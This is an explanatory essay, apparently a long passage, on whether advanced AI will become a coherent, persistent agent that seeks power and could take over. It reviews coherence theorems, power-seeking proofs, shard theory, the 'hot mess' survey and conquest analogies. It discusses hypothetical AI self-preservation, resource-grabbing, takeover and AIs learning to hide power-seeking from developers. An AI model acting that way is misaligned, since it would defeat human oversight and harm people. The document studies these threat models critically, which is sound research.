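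If an agent's preferences are free of contradictions, we can give each outcome a score, called its utility, and describe the agent as maximising it. We can't do this for an AI that prefers coffee to tea, cocoa to coffee, and tea to cocoa, because tea would have to score higher than itself. When outcomes are uncertain, an agent with consistent preferences maximises expected utility, which is the average score weighted by probability. For example, a 50 per cent chance of something worth 10, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 5.

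According to the coherence argument, which builds on the money pump, advanced AIs will not throw away things they value, so they will not have contradictory preferences and will therefore maximise expected utility. Yudkowsky used a similar example to the money pump, with apples and oranges, in the 2021 conversation. He thinks training that penalises this kind of waste pushes all the parts of a system towards consistency, even if none of them calculates a utility.

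Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, found a serious gap in this argument in "Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior" (2018). Any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches, for example, perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to every history of the world in which it twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to every other history. The tea drinker also maximises a utility function, if we suppose that it values going round in circles. So we can't predict what an AI will do just from knowing that it maximises *some* utility function. The argument needs a further assumption, that the AI's preferences are about something simple such as money or the state of the world. That may well be true of an AI that developers train to make money, but then the training supports the conclusion and the money pump argument adds little.

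The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked the mathematics, writing as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems*. For about fifteen years, AI safety researchers had written that theorems prove that any agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse by its own lights. Thornley looked up the theorems they cited and found that none of them proves this. The most famous, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that we can describe an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

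- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same chance of a third does not change which one it prefers.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

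Nothing in the theorem concerns exploitation. The money pump is a separate argument for the axioms, and it has assumptions of its own.

Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. It probably wouldn't, so they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. A trader might try to exploit the gap by getting them to give up the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. But they can avoid the loss by never accepting anything worse than an option they have already turned down. If the agent has no circular preferences, knows which trades are coming and can think ahead, this policy never makes it act against a preference. Such an agent doesn't maximise expected utility, but no trader can use its gaps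 to take its money.

The tea drinker could also adopt the policy and stop at coffee, but only by refusing the cocoa it prefers. So Thornley's criticism weakens the case for a complete ranking more than the case against circular preferences. Some readers objected that he had defined "coherence theorem" too strictly, and that a looser version is still useful, in which an agent that avoids a certain kind of loss must be consistent in a corresponding way. This is a fair defence, but the looser version no longer implies that the agent is a single-minded maximiser. An AI with a gap between running and shutting down might not give up anything to keep running.

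Even an AI that tries to become consistent may not manage it. Grace imagines one that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. Now it prefers apples to oranges, likes oranges and pears equally, and still prefers pears to apples, so its preferences are as contradictory as before. Grace guesses that corrections like this are rarer than ones that help, but doesn't know. She also notes that any pressure towards coherence has a finite strength, which nobody has measured. The tea drinker loses its money only because a trader offers it the right sequence of swaps, and an AI that fixes software may never meet such a trader.

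### Most goals give reasons to seek power

Instrumental convergence is the claim that most final goals give reasons to seek the same means. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for it in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), and Bostrom developed it further. The means usually listed include staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, gathering resources and becoming smarter. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that turns the whole planet, including people, into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

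In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this idea into a theorem. They model the world as a finite set of states, with actions that lead between them. Each state carries a reward, and the agent takes whatever actions earn the most reward over time. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a corridor with three rooms and stay in whichever it likes. It cares mainly about the long run, so only the reward of its final state matters. If we randomly assign four different rewards to the four possible final states, switching off gets the highest reward a quarter of the time, and the agent does best by staying on the other three quarters. With 99 rooms, switching off would be best only one time in a hundred.

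They define the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to get what it wants from there:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards, and R(s) is the reward for *s* itself, which the agent already has. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over possible reward functions. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, because the agent can get only that state's reward, which averages 1/2. If the agent can settle in either of two states, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers.

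The proof applies to agents that act perfectly in a world with finitely many states, and it uses "most" in a special sense. Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards and shuffle them among the states. Staying on is best for "most" reward functions if at least as many shuffles favour it as favour switching off. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) removes the need for perfect action and extends the result to many other ways of making decisions, provided that they can be aimed at different outcomes. This matters for the objection that AI systems are not reliable agents, because even a system that makes mistakes could tend to seek power. Neither result covers how an AI gets its goals.

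Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people. To predict a takeover, one must show that an AI would be willing to permanently disempower humanity to gain power, not just that power would be useful to it.

Thorstad also thinks that counting reward functions is a poor way to predict behaviour. Suppose the designers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a huge network of states that the agent can never leave and where it can only do harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, most shuffles of the rewards favour going there, so counting would suggest that we could make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland. More plausibly, a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all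 much the same and ignore how many there are. But then the number of rooms in the corridor should not affect our predictions either.

His other example is about himself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her. If blackmail and murder were also options, the great majority of ways to shuffle the values would make him prefer some crime. This does not make him any more likely to commit one, because he got his values from his upbringing, not at random.

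This is a good reason not to treat the theorem as a forecast. It is less reassuring about AI, because training doesn't instil exactly the values that developers intend. Thorstad accepts that, but thinks the errors will be too small to matter on this scale. As part of his evidence, he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer as fast as possible, and it refused for the right moral reasons. The answer shows that the model can identify the right action, but not that it would take that action in the middle of a long task. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* gives a reason why simple corrections may fail. Seeking power often produces results that people reward, so developers who punish the cases they notice may teach an AI to hide its power-seeking better.

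J. Dmitri Gallow, a philosopher, questions the conclusion even for agents with random goals. In "Instrumental divergence" he agrees that such agents would tend to keep their options open, but he points out that disempowering humans can also close options, for instance by leaving fewer others to interact with. Gallow also warns that some definitions make the thesis trivially true. For example, power is obviously useful if it means the ability to get what you want without giving anything up.

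Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more limited version. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility and whose goals we know nothing about. If one choice leaves open every option that another does, plus some extra ones, the agent is more likely to take it, and may even run a risk to get it. But real choices usually open some options and close others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can then predict every choice.

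A version of his example has ten possible outcomes. A "veto" lets the agent rule out one of them and gives it one of the other nine at random. A "boost" raises the chance of one outcome to 3 in 12 and leaves the others at 1 in 12 each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally should take the veto, because the boost would leave a 1 in 12 chance of the outcome it hates. An agent that cares about only one outcome should take the boost, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance of success instead of 1 in 9. Which choice offers more power therefore depends on what the agent wants.

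These difficulties disappear if the agent can bring about any outcome it likes, because that ability is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the agent's goals. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts most about AIs with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and much less in a world of many rivals, where grabbing power is risky and rules out things like "a quiet, carefree, private life". A decisive lead would therefore make a takeover more tempting as well as more feasible, so doubts about whether one AI can pull far ahead also weaken the case that it would want to take over.

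Tarsney's results also assume that the AI maximises expected utility, so they cannot be used to show that we will get an AI that does. He says he is sceptical that optimisation will make every advanced AI maximise expected utility.

### Companies want agents

People are building agents on purpose, which is the most straightforward reason to expect them. As Tarsney describes it, a user states an objective in ordinary language, a language model makes a plan, and the surrounding software carries out the plan and adjusts it as results come in. In Grace's terms, goal-directedness automates the high-level strategy. An agent can therefore replace a worker, whereas a system that only answers questions still needs a worker to decide what to ask.

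Grace doubts that this incentive leads all the way to a maximiser. If an AI that pursues a slightly wrong goal with full force can destroy the world, a weaker one will cause smaller disasters first, and customers don't want those either. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to those who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. The most profitable AI would probably have enough agency to do the job without too many unpleasant surprises. Grace adds that this is likely more agency than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the customer.

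In "Reframing Superintelligence" (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, expected advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services instead of a single agent. Each service would do a limited job with limited time and resources. To develop a drug, one service might search the literature, another propose molecules and a third look for side effects, with people choosing what to do next. Together the services could do anything a superintelligence can do, including AI research, but none of them would have goals for the world as a whole. Drexler's proposal extends the idea of tool AI to much more ambitious work, which answers the complaint that a safe AI would be too weak to be useful.

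The AI products of 2026 are more like agents than like Drexler's services. A coding agent receives a goal, makes a plan, edits files, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass. The same general model can also analyse a company's accounts or plan its advertising, so there is no separate, narrow system for each job. The AIs that do part of Anthropic's research with only high-level supervision already make many of the choices Drexler left to people.

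Drexler was more accurate about the work itself. Most runs of these agents have a definite task, a budget and an end, and a person usually chose the task. A customer who pays for a bug fix wants the AI to keep trying until it has fixed the bug, but doesn't need it to have long-term goals for software.

### Three things that "agentic" can mean

An AI can be agentic in at least three ways. It can have coherent preferences, so that its choices never contradict each other. It can have task persistence, so that it keeps working towards one goal over a long task and recovers from its mistakes. Or it can have long-range ambition, so that it cares about outcomes far beyond its current task, perhaps years ahead and all over the world.

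An agent can have one of these properties without the others. A chess program judges every position by a single measure, but that measure covers nothing after checkmate. A coding agent might work on a bug for two days and still give contradictory answers about which of two designs it prefers. Many people have wanted for years to write a great novel but have never got past the first few chapters.

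| Argument | Coherent preferences | Task persistence | Long-range ambition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems require steering | Within a single plan | Yes, if the problem takes long to solve | Only if the problem itself is that large |
| Contradictory preferences cost money | Some support | None | None |
| Most goals give reasons to seek power | Usually assumed | None | Yes, if the goal has no natural limit |
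| Companies want agents | Some support | Strong support | Only if customers ask for it |

The table's strongest entry is for task persistence, which developers can measure, sell and train for directly. A takeover also requires ambition, for which the support is more conditional. Instrumental convergence can turn an innocent goal into an ambitious one, as in Minsky's story about the Riemann hypothesis, but only if the AI will do whatever it takes to make success a little more likely. An AI whose only goal is to finish a report by Friday would gain little from controlling the world. Grace likewise exempts goals that are easy to satisfy or that concern only the near future.

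An ambitious goal could emerge by accident, but people could also give an AI one deliberately. For example, an investor could tell a persistent AI to make a company as profitable as possible over the next twenty years. No amount of profit would be enough to complete that goal, and competitors, regulators and the off switch would all be obstacles to it.

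## Why might minds, human or artificial, not be reliable agents?

People who doubt that AI systems are reliable agents can accept that a machine might become brilliant at physics, persuasion and programming, but they doubt that one steady aim would govern everything it does. If an investor tells an AI to maximise profits for twenty years, for example, it may be pursuing something else by the third year.

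In its strongest form, the objection is that every mind is entirely a large collection of responses, picked up at different times for different reasons, and that nothing forces them to agree. Some conflict, some lapse when attention drifts, and most depend on the situation. For example, a doctor who is expert at diagnosing lung disease may tell every patient to stop smoking and then smoke at lunch. She has the intelligence and information to know better, but her advice comes from her training and her smoking from a habit that the lunch break triggers. On this view, better responses make a mind more capable but not necessarily more consistent. Tests of ability rarely reveal the inconsistency because they usually examine one task at a time.

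If this is right, intelligence and steady purpose are separate properties, and anyone who predicts a takeover has to explain why the same machine would have both.

### A house-tidier made of rules

Grace uses the term pseudo-agent for a system that pushes towards a goal without consistently maximising anything. Her example is a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules. If its body is in the hallway, it moves north. If it is in the kitchen and its hands are by its legs, it raises them to its waist. The rules fix how each part of the machine moves next in every situation it can be in. With enough well-chosen rules, it would tidy the house reliably, and a visitor would naturally say that it wants the house to be tidy.

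Suppose somebody locks the toy cupboard. An agent would look for the key or put the toys in a box, because it chooses actions by predicting their results. The machine makes no predictions and only follows rules, which its designers wrote to keep the house tidy, that link each situation to a movement. Without a rule for locked cupboards, it might keep pushing at the door. It would also never find a strange new way to keep the house tidy, such as persuading the family to buy fewer toys.

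Grace sees no pressure for a rule-following machine to become more coherent, unless its design happens to include reflexes that lead it to change itself. Suppose a machine that tidies a house has one rule that moves newspapers from the table to the shelf and another that moves them back. A person would soon notice the wasted effort and drop one of the rules. The machine could do that only if it also had rules for examining its own rules, which tidying a house doesn't require.

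A machine that only follows rules would be hard to build. If twenty yes-or-no facts about a room affect what the machine should do next, there are about a million possible situations, and forty such facts give about a trillion. Nobody could write a rule for each. A system that learns from examples needs a more general method to handle most situations, and predicting the results of actions is a very general one. So AIs that do varied work will probably have some agency. Grace guessed in 2022 that machine learning was producing systems closer to her rule-follower than to a maximiser, but a coding agent that reads an error message and tries a different repair is already somewhat less like the rule-follower.

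Grace thinks of this as a range. A thermostat is near one end, and a thermostat that also controls the windows intelligently is a little further along. Near the other end is a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, paying for research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire. She suspects that humans are not very far along the range, though far enough to be alarming.

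Training, customers and the disadvantages of contradictory preferences may all push AI systems to become more goal-directed, but only with limited strength. Grace adds that a system needs a certain amount of goal-directedness before it can cause a disaster. A rock has too little and a perfect maximiser presumably has enough, but nobody knows where the threshold is or how fast these pressures are moving AI systems towards it. Suppose they move AI a tenth of the way from rock to perfect maximiser in the next decade. That would be more than enough to cross the threshold if it is a twentieth of the way along, but if it is halfway, the arguments for agency could all be sound and no disaster would follow.

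In Grace's example of what the safer case might look like, an AI that runs Walmart makes strategic plans and forecasts the market, much as a person trying to make Walmart profitable would. It doesn't invent nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because its designers didn't build in that kind of behaviour.

### What kind of agent is a human?

Much of the support for the objection comes from humans, the most intelligent minds we know of. Economists traditionally modelled a person as someone who knows the options, ranks every possible outcome and calculates the best choice. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), found "a complete lack of evidence" that people do, or even can, make these calculations when a choice is at all complex. He proposed modelling people as having limited information and limited ability to calculate, and therefore simplifying their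 choices. He later called this bounded rationality.

One of Simon's examples is a man selling a house who decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price. If offers arrive one at a time, he can take the first that is high enough, without working out the best price he could get. Another example is chess, where Simon estimated that eight moves by each player can unfold in about 10^24 ways. He took two positions from the middle of a game, picked out some clearly won positions, and looked for a move that led to one of them. With this shortcut, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play.

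Simon's chess player is certainly an agent, although he is not a maximiser. He starts from a desired outcome, searches for a way to reach it, and tries another move if his opponent has a good reply. Bounded rationality is therefore a strong argument that minds are not perfectly coherent, but only a weak argument that they cannot plan. It can also limit ambition. The man selling the house stops when the price is good enough, and an AI like him would stop too, unless success raised its standards, as Simon thought it does in people.

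Psychologists have long reported that people also hold circular preferences like the tea drinker's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes a serious challenge to this evidence. Many of the experiments compare choices the same person made at different times, and people who change their minds have not contradicted themselves. Circular choices can even be sensible. The food available to a foraging animal now may be a clue to what will be available soon, and choosing in a circle can then get it the most food.

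This is a good defence of human rationality, but it doesn't support the takeover scenario much. An agent can't be relied on to carry out a three-year plan if its preferences are perfectly consistent at any one time but change within days.

Evolution gives a reason to expect that minds may not be reliable agents. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued that people are "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". Natural selection gave our ancestors a taste for sugar, a desire for sex and a fear of heights, which usually helped them leave more descendants in the conditions of the time. It didn't give them a general desire to leave as many descendants as possible. People now drink diet cola and use contraception, and very few men try to donate as much sperm as they can, although that would be an easy way to have a great many children. By analogy, an AI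 trained to get high scores may end up with many habits that used to produce high scores, and no interest in the score itself.

In their shard theory of human values, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who also worked on the power-seeking theorems, suggested how such habits could form within one lifetime. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a friend's smile, which activates the brain's reward centre. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, so they come more easily in similar situations. After many repetitions, the person has a friendship "shard", a drive that influences decisions when the context triggers it.

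Pope and Turner describe a person's many shards as bidding for plans. If a child has often enjoyed juice, the juice shard favours plans that lead to juice. Other shards may favour pleasing a parent or staying in bed, and the child's decision depends on which shards are active and how strong they are. A person can therefore be generous with friends and ruthless at work without having a master goal that explains both.

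Some brains seem to work roughly like this. In *The Hungry Brain*, the neuroscientist Stephan Guyenet describes how the lamprey, a parasitic fish, decides what to do. Separate regions of its brain handle fleeing, tracking prey and clinging to rocks. Each region sends a signal whose strength depends on the circumstances, and a structure called the striatum gives control of the muscles to the region with the strongest signal.

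Shard theory makes it easier to see how a capable mind could lack a single goal, but it doesn't imply that the mind plans badly. Shards influence the choice between whole plans, so a shard for getting juice can lead someone who understands the world well to make a trip to the shop. The theory also has no formula for which shard determines the choice, so nobody can use it to predict whether an AI's drives would keep conflicting or settle into a stable compromise, which from outside might look like a single goal.

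### Ranking sixty things by coherence

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that minds become less coherent as they become more intelligent. He pointed to humans, who are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet and constantly sabotage themselves. When language models do something unexpected, he wrote, it is ill-conceived and often changes with small details of the wording, and they are almost never pursuing some other clear goal. He also argued that acting only in pursuit of one goal is a very strong constraint, which a more complex system should find harder to satisfy.

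To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited fourteen people he knew, all with a PhD or working towards one. Four of them listed AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions, for a total of 60 entries. Five people, one of whom had also written a list, ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell them his hypothesis, shuffled the order of the entries and asked no one to rank by both qualities. He then averaged the rankings.

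Within each category (living creatures, organisations and AI models), the entries that one group rated more intelligent tended to be rated less coherent by the other group. The AI models were also rated far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution may explain the gap, because extra intelligence persists only in animals that use it to survive and reproduce. But he adds that evolution doesn't reliably produce coherence either. For example, a peacock's tail helps one male beat another but leaves the species worse off.

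He calls the survey a pilot experiment. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed wildly about coherence, which suggests that they understood the question differently. They may also have mistaken aims they didn't understand for disorder. He points out that a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone and only seem less so because we understand less of what it does. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) includes both the survey and experiments on the errors of AI models. The experiments are much better evidence about AI than the survey's rankings.

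A more serious problem is that the question combines two different properties. Sohl-Dickstein asked how well each entry's behaviour fits "trying to optimize a single fixed utility function", and also how far it is from "self-undermining behavior". According to a comment on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique of the 2026 work, having a simple goal is different from having parts that work together. A thermostat has a very simple goal. A good hospital treats patients, trains doctors and does research, so no simple goal describes it, yet its departments may cooperate very well. Someone who keeps making and abandoning the same resolution has a simple enough goal, but their later choices work against their earlier ones.

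If the raters were mostly thinking about simple goals, the result is unsurprising, because intelligent things can pursue more goals, and more complicated ones. The result would not then show that intelligent things undermine their own goals more often. An AI could take over without having a simple goal, but its parts would have to work together.

Another commenter in the same discussion thinks the raters may still have noticed something real. Google is far more capable than when it had fewer than ten employees, but its parts probably fit together less well. A student who crams a theorem for an exam can solve new problems without seeing how the theorem relates to anything else. These examples make it plausible that ability can grow faster than coherence. They give no reason to think that it always does, or that the incoherence cancels out the gain in ability.

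Readers who commented on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* found other flaws. One imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree will never pull the lever, however dry it gets, whereas a rat might learn to. The rat is closer to being an agent, but a simple description fits the oak better, so a rater might call the oak more coherent. Another problem is that the list of organisations probably contained mostly well-known ones. If an organisation can become famous by being either very clever or very well coordinated, famous ones that lack one quality will tend to have the other. The two qualities would then appear to conflict in the list even if they were unrelated among organisations in general.

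Sohl-Dickstein also recognises that a messier mind could be more effective. He suggests measuring effectiveness by multiplying a mind's total capability by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability rises tenfold while the coherent fraction falls from 80 to 40 per cent, the mind is still five times as effective as before. Such a mind might have good reason to stay messy, because removing contradictions takes effort and it may get more of what it wants by spending that effort on its projects.

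### People who pursue distant goals anyway

One reply to the objection, suggested by Yudkowsky's view that hard problems require steering, is that a mind can get results by steering only some of the time. His mouse-catching cat is far from a consistent maximiser, but it steers towards the mouse well enough to kill it, whatever contradictions exist elsewhere in its mind. Similarly, an AI could be very inconsistent about art or its favourite drink and still pursue power consistently enough to gain it.

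This is a good answer to anyone who argues that AI is safe because no physical mind can be a perfect maximiser, but it doesn't address how long an agent must keep its aim. Sable has to do so for three years, while a cat has to do so for only a few minutes and may still give up when it hears a loud noise.

In his reply, Ngo agrees that people often overstate how rational individual humans are. But he points out that many humans spend decades working towards distant and abstract goals, learning whatever skills the goal requires and planning around other people or manipulating them. He thinks an AI anywhere near as agent-like as these people would be cause for serious concern.

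People with that much persistence are unusual, and they often have colleagues and organisations that keep them going. This is less reassuring about AI, because a company that trains one very persistent model can run thousands of copies of it. The human examples show that a mind full of evolved habits and conflicting drives can pursue one aim for most of a lifetime. They are weaker evidence that persistence is enough to succeed. Lenin worked for revolution in Russia for more than twenty years, through prison and exile. In January 1917 he told an audience in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the revolution's decisive battles. The tsar fell less than two months later, in an uprising Lenin had neither planned nor foreseen.

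## How much does success owe to luck, inherited knowledge and familiar conditions?

Lenin is famous because the revolution he planned for happened in his lifetime. Other exiles of his generation planned just as patiently but died before any revolution came, and hardly anyone studies their strategy. A record of success can therefore make a mind look more capable than it is. The takeover scenario relies on two such records. It uses human dominance over other animals as a measure of what intelligence can do, and AI's victories over human experts as a sign of what AI will do next.

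### Luck that looks like skill

Suppose 1,024 people each call ten tosses of a fair coin. Each person has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so we should expect about one perfect record even though nobody has any skill. If the winner wrote a book on how to call coin tosses, the advice would be worthless even though the record was real.

In real careers, an early success brings money, attention and better colleagues, which make the next success easier. The management researchers Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in 2012 that under such conditions the very best performers may be less skilled, on average, than people who did merely well. The reason, which Denrell, Liu and Maslach restate in *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (2022), is that an extreme result suggests that each success made the next more likely, in which case a little early luck can grow into an exceptional record.

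For example, suppose half of all people are skilled and succeed 70 per cent of the time, while the other half succeed 50 per cent of the time. Everybody makes ten attempts. Half of each group work in a steady field, where each attempt is independent, and the rest work in a snowball field, where the first result decides the other nine. Anyone who succeeds exactly eight times must work in the steady field, and there is an 84 per cent chance that they are skilled. Anyone who succeeds all ten times almost certainly works in the snowball field, where succeeding on the first attempt is enough, so the chance that they are skilled is only 59 per cent.

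Denrell and colleagues found a related effect in an online experiment on music downloads. When two songs ended up equally popular, the one that had started badly tended to be the better song. Pay follows a similar pattern. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (2023), Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol matched Swedish wage records with the ability tests that men had taken as conscripts at 18 or 19. Scores rose with earnings up to a point and then levelled off, and the top 1 per cent scored slightly worse than the people just below them.

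A long record of success can be better evidence of skill when luck changes often than when it persists. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, simulated an industry of fifty firms, about half of them skilled, in which new firms replaced the worst-performing tenth in every round. In one version, each firm drew its luck once and kept it, and extreme luck was fairly common. The share of skilled firms rose at first but later fell back to about half, because only extremely lucky firms could survive a hundred rounds. When every firm drew new luck in each round, the share of skilled firms kept rising.

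Luck can't explain an AI's high score on thousands of fresh, unrelated questions, because luck on one question doesn't carry over to the next. A conqueror's luck is more likely to carry over, since one fortunate battle can bring the money and soldiers for the next ten.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that a small force with a modest advantage can sometimes take over a huge region quickly, based on three conquests. He acknowledges that he isn't a historian.

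Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, hoping to conquer an empire of several million people. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlan. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The people of the capital then drove him out with heavy losses, but he found new allies and took the city in 1521. Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he captured the Inca emperor at a meeting, after promising to come in peace. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese, seized ports around the Indian Ocean from much richer states, some of which had more cannon.

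Kokotajlo doesn't accept the objection that these men were simply lucky. All three came from the same small corner of Europe within a few years of each other, and he thinks few similar attempts failed. He attributes their success to somewhat better technology and to skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they got from experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro probably learned from Cortés. The Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with anyone like the Spanish.

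There were more failures than he acknowledges. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force that came to arrest Cortés, later marched about 300 men into Florida, and only four of the party survived. Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513, so the Portuguese never managed to close the Red Sea to rival traders.

If fifty expeditions set out and each had to survive ten moments of great danger with even odds every time, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance that any of them succeeded, so pure luck is a poor explanation for the fall of two empires. But if steel and experience raised the odds to 80 per cent each time, about five of the fifty would succeed. Those five would look like geniuses, although the other forty-five had the same advantages. A mix of luck and modest advantage fits the evidence better than either luck or genius alone. It also does not undermine Kokotajlo's main point, since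 a modest advantage was still enough to bring down an empire occasionally.

Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight books on the conquests and thinks it is misleading to ask how a few Spaniards beat huge empires. The books describe alliances in which each party had its own reasons to fight. In one of them, Stefan Rinke calls Cortés a "typical representative" of the minor nobles seeking their fortunes in the Americas, and treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger war among the region's peoples. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, writes that native people saw a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part.

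Kokotajlo's own figures support this. In the final assault, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so Spaniards made up roughly 1 per cent of his army. Yet the Spaniards ended up in charge, and they later broke their treaties with their allies and ruled them too. This part of the story should worry anyone thinking about AI. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers, and the advisers somehow end up as the real rulers.

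Readers also objected that the conquests succeeded mostly because of European diseases. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached Tenochtitlan only after Cortés had fled the city, that it killed his allies as well as his enemies, and that no plague helped Albuquerque. But Pizarro arrived during both a plague and a civil war, so at least one of the three conquests depended on the society already being in trouble.

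Kokotajlo's analogy between the conquistadors and AI is weakest where it relies on the conquistadors' experience. He admits that no AI would have practice at taking over the world, but suggests that greater intelligence might make up for this. The conquistadors' success doesn't support that suggestion, because by his own account they were about as intelligent as the people they conquered.

### The Stone Age genius

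Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water. Bob can have drinks delivered from across the ocean, along with furniture, electronics and nearly any information he wants. He owes most of this power to the intelligence of Alice and the millions of people who lived between them, rather than his own. Bob's society also coordinates far better than Alice's, since it has banks and instant messages, while hers had occasional meetings of tribes.

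This weakens Bostrom's argument from human dominance over other animals. If human power comes mostly from sharing and storing discoveries, then an AI with the mind of one very clever person has about as much power as Alice until it gains access to what everyone else has made. Grace notes that even today, someone with an IQ of 130 earns only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average intelligence.

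She applies the same point to weapons. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, and it did not become a quick job when John von Neumann, perhaps the quickest mind of his century, joined. She argues that we should not expect an AI somewhat smarter than von Neumann to invent better weapons on its own, since the comparison is off "by a factor of about a hundred thousand".

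Grace then concedes part of the argument. Her best guess is that AI systems will easily do better than people at absorbing humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating, which would put them in an even stronger position than a comparison of individual intelligence suggests. Some knowledge is in habits, workshops and machines rather than on the internet, but an AI could learn that too if people let it take part in their work. The Manhattan Project comparison also assumes a single AI. A company that runs 300,000 copies, as in "AI 2027", has more minds than the project did, and Grace accepts that a group of AIs that size could make great progress.

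So her argument is strong against a lone genius in a computer and much weaker against a large population of AIs. It also implies that people have some control over how powerful an AI becomes. Bob's power depends on whether anyone employs him, pays him or listens to him, and people may decide not to give AIs money, property or a vote. Bostrom's AI would get around this with secret accomplices and stolen money, but it would then lack much of what makes Bob powerful.

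### When is an expert's judgement worth trusting?

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied experts' mistakes, and Gary Klein, who admired their skill, had spent their careers on opposite sides of a dispute about experts. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they were surprised to agree that people develop reliable intuitions only if their surroundings contain regular clues to what will happen and they get enough practice to learn those clues.

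Firefighters and nurses usually have both reliable signs to go on and enough practice to learn them. There are probably early signs that a burning building is about to collapse, and an experienced commander has seen enough fires to recognise them. Nurses in a newborn unit could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. By contrast, no amount of practice makes a trader's hunches about a stock reliable, because if public information could predict the price, the price would already have changed. Kahneman and Klein also discuss the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, whose long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task itself is impossible, since history depends on accidents that nobody can foresee.

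Sometimes experience makes judgement worse. An early twentieth-century doctor was proud of predicting which patients on a ward would soon develop typhoid. He felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between, so he was spreading the disease himself, and every new case seemed to confirm his skill.

Kahneman and Klein think that most professionals are skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. An auditor may be excellent at checking unpaid bills and poor at noticing fraud, and firefighters who know houses well may misjudge a skyscraper with unexpected damage. Experts are also inconsistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose 861 patients from personality tests, and built a simple statistical model of how each clinician decided. The models were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Kahneman and Klein write that the only plausible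 explanation is that the clinicians' judgements were too inconsistent from case to case. So a machine that learned only the experts' own habits could beat them by applying those habits every time.

### Go and arithmetic

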